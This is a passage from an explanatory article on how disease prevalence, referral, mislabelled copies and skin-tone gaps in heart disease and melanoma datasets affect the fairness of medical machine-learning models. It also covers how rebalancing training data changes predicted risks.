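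The best evidence that the difference is physical comes from SCAPIS, a Swedish study of about 30,000 people aged 50 to 65 from the general population. Because the researchers looked for disease in everyone, the results did not depend on whose symptoms doctors took seriously. *Trends in risk factors among young patients with acute myocardial infarction* cites SCAPIS as finding that men developed narrowed coronary arteries 11 to 13 years earlier than women, and that their risk was still four times as high after adjustment for lifestyle, social and economic factors. This doesn't show whether hormones or something else protects women, but it makes missed diagnoses an unlikely explanation for most of the gap at that age.

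Women's risk of cardiovascular disease largely catches up with men's later in life. In Finland, 40-year-old men have a 73% chance of developing it in their remaining lifetime and 40-year-old women have a 71% chance, according to *Gender and Educational Trends in Lifetime Risk, Age at Onset, Expectancy*. *Assessment of Lifetime Risk for Cardiovascular Disease* cites an older American estimate with a wider gap, 51.7% for men and 39.2% for women from age 50. The size of the difference therefore depends on which diseases researchers count and how old their patients are.

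The balance of men and women in a heart failure data set depends partly on which types of heart failure it includes. *Sex-specific risk factors for new-onset heart failure* found almost equal lifetime risks of the condition, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, at 24.5% for men and 23.3% for women. But men more often had the type with a reduced ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat (18.1% against 11.9%), while women more often had the type with a normal ejection fraction (11.5% against 6.4%). A data set that includes only the first type will contain more men even if its researchers recruit without bias.

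The choice of label can change which sex has more cases. In a study in Isfahan, Iran, men had 352 heart attacks per 100,000 person-years and women had 186. Unstable angina, chest pain from a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, was more common in women, with 584 cases per 100,000 person-years against 352 in men. These figures, from *National and Subnational Trends in Ischemic Heart Disease Burden in Iran, 1990–2023*, may partly reflect how doctors tell the two conditions apart, often with a blood test that works differently in men and women.

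Heart disease also presents differently in women and men. Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, but women more often have other symptoms alongside it, such as nausea or breathlessness. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, differ too. In two of the chest leads, the international definition of a heart attack requires one segment of the trace to rise by 1.5 mm in women but by at least 2 mm in men. *Demonstrating Rosa* (2020), a paper on a tool for fairer data analysis, cites a University of Leeds study in which women with a STEMI, a severe kind of heart attack that changes the ECG, were 59% more likely than men to be misdiagnosed at first. These women were eventually diagnosed correctly, so the figure does not show how many others were never recorded as ill.

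### One troponin threshold or two

Dying heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors diagnose a heart attack partly by checking whether a patient's troponin is above the level that 99% of healthy people stay below. For troponin I, a common form of the protein, that level is about 36 nanograms per litre in men and 15 in women.

If a hospital uses a single troponin threshold of 26, it will miss a woman whose level of 20 is abnormal for women and flag a man whose level of 30 is normal for men. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) cites a review that found that standard troponin criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women. If a hospital's records then become training data, some of these women are labelled "healthy", and a model learns to repeat the mistake. *Sex-specific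 cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank* (St. Pierre, Kaczmarski and colleagues, 2024), which built risk models from 20,542 people's data, also attributes underdiagnosis in women partly to a lack of sex-specific criteria.

A Scottish trial called High-STEACS tested separate thresholds for men and women on about 48,000 patients with a suspected heart attack. The new thresholds and a more sensitive troponin test together identified 42% more women with heart muscle injury and 6% more men. But the share of women with heart muscle injury who had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year only fell from 18% to 17%, a difference well within chance.

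One reason may be that treatment did not change as much as diagnosis. Even with the new thresholds, only 15% of women with heart muscle injury had a procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery, compared with 34% of men. Another is that troponin also rises for reasons other than a blocked artery, and patients with these other causes may not benefit from heart attack treatment. Separate thresholds can still make a model's training labels more accurate, but whether this helps patients depends on what doctors do with the labels.

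### The Cleveland patients

The most widely used heart disease data came from the Cleveland Clinic in the 1980s. Aha (1988), in *Heart Disease Databases*, describes the Cleveland file and three others from Budapest, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts all four. The Cleveland file contains 303 patients:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Prevalence |
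|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 114 | 92 | 206 | 55% |
| Women | 25 | 72 | 97 | 26% |
| Total | 139 | 164 | 303 | 46% |

The file has both kinds of imbalance between groups. There are twice as many men as women, and the men are twice as likely to be ill. The odds of illness are 3.6 times as high for men, less than the ratio of 4.75 between groups A and B in the running example. With only 25 ill women, even testing a model on the whole file would measure its sensitivity for women only to within about 19 percentage points either way.

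Doctors had referred all of these patients for angiography, an X-ray examination that uses dye to show the inside of the coronary arteries, so the group does not represent the public. That is why 46% of them are ill, compared with about 5% of American adults. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) also counts patients as ill only if a major vessel is narrowed by more than 50%. Patients whose chest pain comes from smaller vessels, a condition more common in women, therefore count as healthy.

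The doctors who collected the data knew that referral mattered. In *International application of a new probability algorithm*, Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989) built a model from the Cleveland patients and tested it at the other hospitals. Heart disease prevalence among patients having angiography at those hospitals ranged from 38% in Budapest to 84% in Switzerland. On average, the model overestimated risk by 10 percentage points in Budapest and 5 in Long Beach, and underestimated it by 7 in Switzerland. They recommended such models for patients with chest pain in groups with intermediate prevalence, not for screening the public.

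### How referral can invent a sex difference

Referral changes the odds of illness in a file according to a simple rule:

odds in the file = odds in the population × (share of ill people referred / share of healthy people referred)

If doctors refer men and women in the same way, prevalence rises in both sexes but the odds ratio between them stays the same. If they don't, the file can show a difference between the sexes that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose a town has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 5% of each have coronary heart disease. Doctors refer 40% of the ill men and 4% of the healthy men. The table compares three ways of referring women.

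| | Ill people referred | Healthy people referred | Prevalence in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 380 | 34% |
| Women, if doctors overlook half of the ill women they would have referred as men | 100 | 380 | 21% |
| Women, if doctors refer twice as many healthy women to be safe | 200 | 760 | 21% |
| Women, if doctors refer only those with strong signs of disease | 100 | 95 | 51% |

The second and third rows show the same prevalence for opposite reasons. Doctors neglect women in one and are more careful with them in the other. In the last row, women appear more prone to heart disease than men. A researcher who has only the file can't tell which of these happened, or whether men and women in the population really differed to begin with.

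Referral may have shaped the Cleveland data. Of the 23 patients without chest pain, 7 (30%) had coronary disease, compared with 9 of the 50 (18%) whose pain did not seem to come from the heart, even though patients without chest pain should be among the least likely to have the disease. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, suggests that doctors sent patients without pain for angiography only when something else looked wrong. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appears at all four hospitals. Doctors who expected less heart disease in women could have been similarly selective in referring them, though the file doesn't show whether they were.

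### Copies in which women look sicker

That hint isn't visible in the file as documented, because its chest pain labels are backwards. Pattabhi compared the file with the original Cleveland study and found that the documentation swaps the codes for "asymptomatic" and typical angina, the classic chest pain of heart disease. The same error affects the other three files. Of 32 papers that reported which kind of chest pain raised or lowered risk, 22 got the direction wrong because of the labels, and nine of those offered a medical explanation for the false result.

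Most models make almost the same predictions with the wrong labels as with the right ones, because they only use which patients share a code. Language models that process the labels as words are more affected. Given only a patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, three of them had an AUROC 0.12 to 0.33 lower with the wrong labels.

Some popular copies of the data contain a second error that reverses the outcome, so ill patients appear healthy and healthy patients appear ill. In the Cleveland file, this changes the prevalence from 55% to 45% in men and from 26% to 74% in women. *Effectively Predicting the Presence of Coronary Heart Disease Using Machine Learning Classifiers* reports 165 ill patients out of 303 and concludes that women are more likely than men to have heart problems. The original file has 139 ill and 164 healthy patients, so the paper probably used a reversed copy. Checking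 the model's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, but comparing the conclusion with basic cardiology would have.

### What Straw and colleagues found

Straw and colleagues asked whether published heart disease models work equally well for men and women. They searched for papers in 2022 and read 60 in full. Only three reported differences in performance between the sexes. Women were in the minority in every paper that gave the numbers of men and women.

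Straw and colleagues then rebuilt models for two public datasets. The first records which of 299 heart failure patients died, and the second covers coronary disease. They call the second the Cleveland data, but it must be a larger compilation, because they trained on 522 patients and Cleveland has only 303. For each dataset, they trained random forests on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with a threshold of 50%.

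| | Heart failure | Coronary disease |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy for men | 85% | 86% |
| Ill women missed | 36% | 25% |
| Ill men missed | 28% | 13% |

In the heart failure file, "ill" means the patient died. Accuracy was nearly equal for the two sexes despite a large gap in missed cases.

The two gaps probably have different causes. In the coronary dataset, the model missed more ill women and raised more false alarms about healthy men, a pattern that a shared threshold tends to produce when fewer women are ill. But the model also ranked women less accurately, with an AUROC about 4 points lower than for men. In the heart failure dataset, 32% of women and 32% of men died, so a difference in prevalence can't be the cause of that gap.

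Chance could explain these gaps. Only 34 women in the heart failure file died, so the 8-point gap there is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points. The 12-point gap in the coronary file is stronger evidence, but it is still a little under two standard errors because the compilations of these data contain only about 50 different ill women. Straw and colleagues report much smaller *p*-values because they compared the 100 repetitions of the analysis as if each were a separate experiment. Repeating the analysis adds no new patients, so their tests show that the gap is stable for these patients but not whether it would appear in others.

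They also tried several remedies:

- **Leaving out sex.** This halved the gap in missed cases for heart failure, from 7.5 to 3.8 points, but widened it slightly for coronary disease, from 11.7 to 12.5.
- **Adding synthetic women.** They created artificial patients by interpolating between real ones until the sexes were equal in number. For heart failure, the share of cases missed rose to 85% in women and 67% in men. For coronary disease, it fell to 5% in women and 12% in men, so the gap reversed.
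- **Training on one sex.** For coronary disease, a model trained only on women missed 4% of ill women and 23% of ill men. One trained only on men missed 22% and 12%.
- **Penalising unequal errors.** A method called Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting reduced the gap for coronary disease from 28 to 19 points compared with ordinary boosting, but accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. It made almost no difference for heart failure.

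The results with synthetic women are somewhat suspect because some of those women seem to have ended up in the test data. The women-only training set for heart failure must have included synthetic women, since it had 136 patients and the whole file had only 105 women. In the original file, 32% of the women died. If the same share of women in the test had died, missing 85% of those deaths would have misclassified at least 28% of the women. Accuracy for women would then have been at most 72%, but Straw and colleagues report 78%.

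The coronary results have the same problem. The error rates imply that at most 29% of the women in the original tests were ill, compared with at least 41% after balancing. The fall in missed cases from 25% to 5% therefore comes from comparing two different sets of women, and may be a poor guide to how the model would work for real women.

Straw and colleagues conclude that their remedies could not remove the disparities. This conclusion fits the heart failure file better than the coronary one, where three of the four remedies reduced or reversed the gap. They acknowledge that the files are small and that the disease may be harder to predict in one sex.

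Newer studies of heart data do not consistently find that models work worse for women. Aston and colleagues trained a random forest to detect irregular heartbeats, and it did almost equally well for both sexes. So did the model for detecting an enlarged heart in the 2026 study of hidden subgroups. Neither study concerns coronary disease, where prevalence differs more between the sexes, but both are evidence against the idea that models generally perform poorly on women's heart data.

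Software that measures disparities cannot distinguish real differences between groups from faults in the data. Aequitas, a European project on fair AI, ran its tool on a small set of ECG recordings and found that diagnoses of coronary artery disease were unequally distributed between the sexes. The project then generated ten synthetic patients for every combination of sex and diagnosis, and the disparity score became almost ideal. But if the men really did have more coronary disease, this removed a real difference from the data. The project does advise developers to consider both how common a disease really is in each group and how many cases are needed to train a model.

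### How much of the male skew is biology?

One way to answer is to compare the share of men among the ill in the training files with the share in larger studies.

| | Men as a share of the ill |
|---|---|
| US adults with coronary heart disease | 62% |
| First heart attacks in Tromsø, Norway | 67% |
| Swedes aged 50 to 65, if men's risk is four times women's | 80% |
| Cleveland file | 82% |
| Compilation of all four hospitals | 90% |

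The Norwegian figure comes from *Sex differences in the diabetes-related risk of incident myocardial infarction*, which reports 2,626 men among 3,942 people with a first heart attack. The Swedish figure is based on assumed equal numbers of men and women.

The Cleveland file has a far higher share of men than American patients as a whole. But its patients were 54 years old on average, and the Swedish study suggests that biology alone would produce nearly the same share at about that age. Biology may therefore account for most of the skew among Cleveland's ill patients. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish study defined disease differently and biases in referral could have cancelled each other out.

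Men make up 56% of the 164 healthy patients. Women's lower rate of coronary disease can't by itself explain why the file has fewer healthy women than healthy men. Doctors may have sent men for angiography more readily because they expected to find disease, though in a group this small the surplus of men could also be chance.

Men's share of the ill patients rises from 82% in Cleveland to 90% in the merged data mostly because of how patients were recruited. Men make up 194 of the 200 patients at the Long Beach hospital, which treated veterans, and 113 of the 123 Swiss patients. Both groups also had an unusually high prevalence of heart disease. Merging them with the others adds many ill men and very few women, so being male becomes a sign that a patient came from a hospital with sicker patients. In a merged copy of 918 patients, which has been downloaded about 290,000 times, the odds of illness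 are 4.9 times as high for men as for women, compared with 3.6 times in Cleveland alone.

In the heart failure file, 65% of the patients are men, compared with 56% of Americans living with heart failure. Part of the difference may come from the type of heart failure. The patients' average ejection fraction was 38%, well below normal, so most seem to have had the type that is more common in men. The lifetime risks for that type imply that about 60% of people with it are men.

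Missed diagnosis is the hardest part to measure because undiagnosed women do not appear in the records. The Scottish troponin trial gives a rough upper limit on its effect. If better testing added 42% more women and 6% more men to the Norwegian study, men would still make up 60% of the patients, down from 67%. The true effect is probably smaller, since not all of the extra patients in Scotland had had a heart attack.

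## Skin tone and skin cancer images

Melanoma is a stronger example of a physiological difference than heart disease. American men are about twice as likely as women to have coronary heart disease, while white Americans develop melanoma about 28 times as often as Black Americans, mostly because of skin pigment. The difference in melanoma rates doesn't explain why public collections of skin images include so little dark skin, since most of their images show harmless lesions.

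### How much rarer melanoma is on dark skin

The table gives age-adjusted rates of incidence (new cases in a year) rather than prevalence, as yearly averages for 2012 to 2016. They come from *Melanoma Incidence and Mortality, United States* (2019) by the CDC, the US national public health agency, which uses the official US cancer registries. Hispanic people can also appear in the other rows.

| | New cases | New cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
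|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 71,801 | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 190 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 1,725 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 239 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Black | 372 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Everyone | 77,698 | 21.8 | 2.5 |

The gap has not closed since. For 2016 to 2020, *Precision Oncology in Melanoma* gives rates of 30.6 for white patients and 0.9 for Black patients.

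Most melanomas are thought to come from ultraviolet light, which damages the DNA of skin cells. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, protects the deeper layers of skin from that light, as Culp and Lunsford explain in *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* (2019).

Acral lentiginous melanoma offers a check on this explanation because it grows on the palms, the soles and under the nails, and sunlight seems to play little part in it. If melanin causes the gap, this type should be about equally common in everyone. Holman, King and colleagues (2023), in *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage*, found similar rates of 2.3 cases per million white people and 1.8 per million Black people. For all other melanomas, which mostly come from sunlight, their rates add up to about 282 and 8 per million, a 34-fold gap.

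Detection may account for some of the difference. White people have 57 times as many non-acral melanomas as Black people among those found before spreading, but only 9 times as many among those found after reaching distant parts of the body. White people are 8 times as likely to die of melanoma. If doctors overlook early melanomas in Black patients, the 57-fold figure is too high. But late diagnosis adds to advanced cancers and deaths among Black patients, so the eightfold and ninefold figures are probably too low. Even an eightfold difference would be much larger than the difference between men and women in heart disease.

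### Later diagnosis and a different appearance

Melanoma is rarer in Black Americans but more often fatal for those who get it. Culp and Lunsford compared stage at diagnosis for 2011 to 2015 and five-year survival for patients diagnosed from 2001 to 2014. The survival figures leave out deaths from other causes.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed before the cancer spread | 55% | 78% |
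| Diagnosed after it reached distant parts of the body | 16% | 5% |
| Five-year survival, all stages | 66% | 90% |
| Five-year survival, diagnosed before it spread | 86% | 98% |
| Five-year survival, diagnosed after distant spread | 19% | 20% |

If Black patients had the same survival rate as white patients at each stage, but were still diagnosed as late as they are now, about 77% would live for five years. Later diagnosis therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the survival gap. Some of the rest may come from differences within a stage. *Differences in Thickness-Specific Incidence and Factors Associated With Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that 21% of Black patients had a tumour in the thickest category at diagnosis, compared with 6% of white patients. *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* gives more recent survival rates of 68% for Black patients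 and 93% for white patients, a gap of about the same size.

Melanomas in Black patients also tend to grow in different places. *Distinct presentation of melanoma in Black patients* (2024) found that 52% of them were on the leg or foot, compared with 15% in white patients. They can also look different. Doctors often check moles for asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and a large diameter. Acral melanoma may instead look like a bruise on the foot or under a nail. Nodular melanoma, which makes up a larger share of cases in Black patients than in white patients, is often round, symmetrical and a single colour.

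Researchers disagree about what share of melanomas in Black patients are acral. Culp and Lunsford put it at 46% of the melanomas whose type the registries recorded, but the registries gave no specific type for 64% of cases. Holman and colleagues count those cases as non-acral, which lowers the share to 18%. They object to the common statement that acral melanoma is the main type in Black people. Some of the unspecified cases were probably acral, so the true share likely lies between the two figures.

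Melanin helps explain why melanoma is rarer in darker skin and looks different there. It prevents most of the melanomas that sunlight would otherwise cause but few of those with other causes, so melanomas with other causes make up a larger share of the remaining cases. In Jones and colleagues' terms, a prevalence difference has produced a presentation difference.

A model trained mostly on melanomas from light skin may therefore do badly on the kinds that people with dark skin get. Similarly, in the example of the rash and the swelling, a model without group information did not use the sign typical of group B. White patients could supply some of the missing examples, since they have roughly seven times as many acral melanomas in total as Black patients. But the acral type makes up only 0.8% of white patients' melanomas, so a random sample of 1,000 of their melanomas would include about eight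 acral ones.

### Race, skin tone and the Fitzpatrick scale

Cancer registries record race, which is only loosely related to skin tone, the trait that affects an image. Skin tone varies widely among Black Americans, and Culp and Lunsford cite a survey in which 13% of Black respondents reported a sunburn in the past year. Asian Americans get melanoma nearly as rarely as Black Americans, though many have much lighter skin, so visible skin tone can't explain every difference between the groups.

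Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help doctors choose safe doses of ultraviolet light for treating psoriasis. The scale runs from type I, skin that always burns and never tans, to type VI, skin that almost never burns. The original version had only four types, all for white skin. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later.

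The scale therefore describes how skin reacts to sunlight, which makes it more useful for estimating cancer risk than for describing a photograph. People who label images have to guess the type from the skin's colour, which changes with the lighting. The scale also has only two types for the whole range of brown and black skin. Researchers often merge even these two types to get enough images, as Franco, Mahlow and colleagues did in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026).

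### What public image collections contain

*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covers 21 open collections with 106,950 images. About three quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex, but only 2,236 (2.1%) came with a Fitzpatrick skin type, and 1.3% with ethnicity. Of the 14 collections that named a country of origin, 11 came only from Europe, North America or Oceania.

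Among the images with a recorded skin type, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. These eleven images are about 0.5% of that group, roughly the same as Black patients' share of US melanoma cases. Black people made up 12% of the US population in 2010, according to *Association Between Area Deprivation Index and Melanoma Stage at Presentation*. The match between the two figures is partly luck, because one describes skin type and the other race, and no skin type was recorded for the other 98% of the images. But it shows how someone could conclude that such a collection simply reflects who gets melanoma.

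Some later collections include more dark skin. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* used two of them to compare skin types, and types V and VI made up 14% of the test images.

### Why rare cancers don't justify missing images

The low rate of melanoma in people with dark skin explains why a collection has few images of melanoma on dark skin, but not why it has few images of dark skin that is healthy or has harmless moles or rashes. About two thirds of the 10,015 images in HAM10000, a widely used collection, show ordinary moles.

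Suppose a country's population is 12% dark-skinned, and these people have 0.5% of the melanomas. A developer collects 1,000 images of melanomas and 9,000 of harmless lesions. If the melanomas are a fair sample, five of them will be on dark skin. The number of harmless lesions on dark skin depends on how the developer finds them:

| | Melanomas on dark skin | Harmless lesions on dark skin | Share with melanoma |
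|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin is equally scarce in both | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| People with dark skin seek help for a harmless lesion a quarter as often as others | 5 | about 300 | 1.6% |
| Harmless lesions match the population | 5 | 1,080 | 0.5% |

The second row has more than six times as many harmless lesions as the first, even though it allows for the argument that the collection should match a clinic's patients instead of the general population. In support of that argument, people with dark skin have fewer moles, and *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 review, suggests that they see doctors less often about conditions such as melanoma. It also matters whether they go less often because they have fewer moles or because they have worse access to a dermatologist, since only the first reason is physiological.

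The argument is even stronger for tools that diagnose skin diseases in general. Melanin doesn't prevent eczema or ringworm, so low rates of melanoma can't be the reason that general dermatology images show too little dark skin. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* cites an analysis in which dark skin appeared in only 4% to 18% of the images in dermatology textbooks. *Deep learning for AI-based diagnosis of skin-related neglected tropical diseases* reports a shortage of images of tropical skin diseases and of people of colour.

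More images of harmless lesions on dark skin would help a developer measure the false positive rate more precisely. If the true rate is 20%, a test with 45 harmless lesions would measure it to within about 12 percentage points either way, and a test with 1,080 would measure it to within about 2. Adding such images to the training data would also give the model more examples of ordinary moles on dark skin.

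However, adding only harmless lesions could make the model miss more cancers. In the first row, melanoma is equally common in the images of light and dark skin. In the last row, its odds are 1 to 216 on dark skin and about 1 to 8 on light skin, so a model that can recognise skin tone will learn to predict much lower risks for dark skin. If the rest of the image is as informative as the test score in the running example, a model with a decision threshold of 10% would find 86% of melanomas on light skin and 28% on dark skin. Its predictions would nevertheless be calibrated for patients with the same mix of lesions.

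Developers therefore also need more images of melanoma on dark skin, but physiology makes them hard to collect. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, projects 112,000 new melanomas in 2026. If Black patients' share stays at 0.5%, they will have about 540 of them. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 points takes about 100 cases, or nearly a fifth of that total. One hospital can't collect that many in a year, but a network of hospitals could over several years. Norori and colleagues suggest that synthetic images could also fill gaps in collections of skin images.

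### The claim that accuracy halves

Norori and colleagues also write that neural networks for skin lesions are about half as accurate on Black patients as their creators claimed, and that the training data often include only 5% to 10% Black patients. Franklin, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociodemographic Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms*, restate the accuracy claim as "50% diagnostic accuracy" and warn that such models may lead doctors to miss melanomas. But half the claimed accuracy is different from 50% accuracy, since half of a claimed 70% would be 35%.

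Norori and colleagues cite only a preprint of a small study from Uganda, later published by Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023) as *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*. The study tested one app, Skin Image Search, on 123 photographs that patients had sent to a telehealth company. The correct diagnosis was among the app's top five suggestions for 21 images, or 17%, compared with the 69.9% that the app's maker had reported. The app's first choice was correct for 8.9% of images, compared with a reported 31.6%. The estimate of 5% to 10% comes from the same study and describes only this app's training images.

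The study did not test skin cancer detection. The growths the paper mentions are harmless, such as cysts and corns. Fungal infections were the largest group, with 33 images, and the app got none of them right. Three general practitioners made the reference diagnoses from the photographs, so some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

The study also had no light-skinned patients for comparison. The app could recognise only 33 diseases, and its training images came from an online service whose users probably had a different mix of illnesses from the patients in the study. It might have done badly on photographs of fungal infections from light-skinned patients too. Kamulegeya and colleagues suggest that the training images included too few fungal infections. Their results are a good reason not to rely on this app in Uganda, but they can't show how much of its failure was due to skin tone.

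### A fairer test, and what has changed since

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) supplied the missing comparison between light and dark skin in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*. They collected 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics and called the collection Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). It has 208 images of the lightest skin (types I and II) and 207 of the darkest (types V and VI). The researchers matched patients in these two groups by diagnostic category, age, sex and the date of the photograph. As a result, 23.6% of the lesions on the lightest skin and 23.2% of those on the darkest are malignant.

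They tested three models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The table gives the AUROC:

| | Earlier tests | All of DDI | Types I and II | Types V and VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On average, the models scored about 25 points lower on DDI's images of the lightest skin than on the earlier tests, and another 12 points lower on its images of the darkest skin, so much of the drop had nothing to do with dark skin. DDI is a hard test for any skin type because it contains uncommon diseases and lesions suspicious enough for a biopsy.

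The gaps in AUROC are also uncertain because types V and VI include only 48 malignant lesions. Only the HAM10000 model's gap is larger than two standard errors. The difference in missed cancers is clearer. At its usual threshold, DeepDerm found 69% of the malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Dermatologists, who label many training images, also did worse on dark skin.

The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models by training them further on some of the DDI images. This closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin. A few hundred suitable images were enough, so dark skin did not make the task impossible, and the models seem to have lacked examples. But the training and test images came from the same clinics, so the models may not have improved as much on photographs from elsewhere.

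These models are now old, and it is harder to say how well current ones work on dark skin. The 2025 review still found that developers had trained models largely on lighter skin, and that many studies could not compare skin types because they lacked data on skin tone. In 2026, Franco and colleagues tested newer classifiers on DDI, including some designed for quantum computers, which they simulated on ordinary ones. Performance still differed between skin types. The researchers also tried training methods that penalise such differences, but rejected some of the versions with the smallest gaps because they had become worse overall at recognising malignant lesions. The best model they trained came close to PanDerm, a large dermatology model that they consider state of the art.

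DDI is too small to settle the question. Franco and colleagues kept a fifth of it for each test, which leaves about ten malignant lesions from types V and VI. They repeated the experiment five times with different splits, but all five drew on the same 48 lesions. Such a test might not show whether a new model is much better than DeepDerm on dark skin or only slightly better.

### Can a developer limit the tool to light skin?

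A developer might answer that the tool is only for people with light skin. Many medical products are made for particular groups, and a test for children isn't usually called biased for failing on adults. More than nine in ten US melanomas occur in white patients, so withholding a good tool from them until it works for everyone could lead to preventable deaths.

This answer is most convincing for mass screening. Suppose a tool finds 90% of melanomas and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. If everyone used it once a year, it would raise about 400 false alarms for each melanoma it found among white Americans and about 11,000 among Black Americans. Excluding people with dark skin from such a programme would spare many of them an unnecessary biopsy, and few would miss an early diagnosis.

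The argument for exclusion is less convincing for a patient who already has a suspicious patch on the sole of her foot. Her risk is far higher than her group's average, and doctors tend to diagnose people like her late. If the tool excludes her, she has to rely on a doctor who may also be worse at recognising melanoma on dark skin. Cross and colleagues' objection to such exclusions is convincing for patients like her.

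A limit on skin type is also hard to apply. Race would be a poor guide, so someone would have to judge each patient's Fitzpatrick type, perhaps from the same photograph the tool analyzes. A stated limit also doesn't prevent people with other skin types from using the tool. Skin Image Search was free online, and its maker tested it in Uganda despite estimating that at most a tenth of the training images showed black skin.

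Regulators can authorise a device and require more testing once it is on sale. The FDA did this in January 2024 with DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors assess suspicious lesions. The manufacturer's further tests had to include groups in which melanoma is rare, because the earlier studies had few melanomas from them. Until those tests are done, patients with dark skin can benefit from the device, but it may work less well for them than the early studies suggest.

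## Rebalancing the training data, and the case against it

Rebalancing is a common response to imbalance that changes the mix of training cases before a model learns from them. Several medical statisticians have tested it and advise against doing it by default, while some fairness researchers report that it helps small groups. They disagree mostly because they balance different things and measure success on different populations.

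### Ways to change the mix

The running example has 1,700 ill people and 8,300 healthy ones. Suppose a developer wants to balance the two groups. Random undersampling drops 6,600 of the healthy people. Random oversampling adds copies of randomly chosen ill people until there are 8,300, so each appears about 4.9 times on average. Reweighting multiplies each ill person's loss by about 4.9. Oversampling and reweighting have the same effect on average, because multiplying a loss by five gives the same sum as adding it five times.

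SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates artificial ill people instead of copies. For each ill person, the program finds the five most similar ill people and picks one. It takes the difference between the two people's measurements, multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the first person's measurements. If one patient is 50 with a blood pressure of 140, the other is 60 with a blood pressure of 160, and the random number is 0.3, the artificial patient is 53 with a blood pressure of 146. This makes less sense for yes-or-no measurements such as smoking, where a value of 0.3 has no clear meaning. A variant called ADASYN creates more of its artificial patients near the border between ill and healthy.

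Averaging two photographs of moles would produce a blur, so developers can instead train a model to generate new images. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. They first trained a diffusion model on real images, including many without a diagnosis. They then used it to generate images with a particular diagnosis and, in some versions, of patients from a particular group, such as a chest X-ray of a woman with fluid in her lungs. Finally, they trained a diagnostic model on real and generated images together, choosing the ratio for each task.

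### Balancing labels, groups or all four cells

A developer can use any of these methods to balance the labels, the groups, or all four combinations of group and label. In the running example, oversampling would give these numbers:

| | Ill, A | Healthy, A | Ill, B | Healthy, B | Prevalence in A | Prevalence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,600 | 6,400 | 100 | 1,900 | 20% | 5% |
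| Labels balanced | 7,812 | 6,400 | 488 | 1,900 | 55% | 20% |
| Groups balanced | 1,600 | 6,400 | 400 | 7,600 | 20% | 5% |
| All four cells balanced | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 50% | 50% |

Balancing only the labels still leaves group B with one in seventeen of the ill people, and the disease stays just as rare in group B if only the groups are balanced. Removing both imbalances requires equal numbers in all four cells, the ill and healthy people in each group. Oversampling can achieve this by using each ill person from group B 64 times. Undersampling would keep 100 people in each cell and discard 96% of the data.

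The next table shows the effect on the best possible model that uses both test score and group, with a decision threshold of 50%.

| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 62% | 32% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Labels balanced | 86% | 63% | 18% | 5% |
| Groups balanced | 62% | 32% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| All four cells balanced | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

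Balancing the groups changes nothing here, because the odds of illness within each group stay the same. Balancing the labels raises sensitivity in both groups but leaves a 24-point gap between them. Balancing all four combinations of group and label closes the gap. In group B, the model then detects 52 more of the 100 ill people and raises about 289 more false alarms.

### What balancing does to a patient's risk

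Consider everyone in the data with the same measurements. If each ill person among them appears *k* times and each healthy person once, the odds of illness in that set of people are *k* times as high as before. Dropping healthy people has the same effect. To balance the labels, *k* has to be the number of healthy people divided by the number of ill people:

odds after balancing = true odds × (healthy people / ill people)

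In the running example, *k* is 8,300/1,700, or about 4.9. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Balancing raises these to 0.54, and the model gives a risk of 35%. The rarer the disease, the larger the error:

| True risk | Risk after balancing if 17% of the data are ill | Risk after balancing if 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
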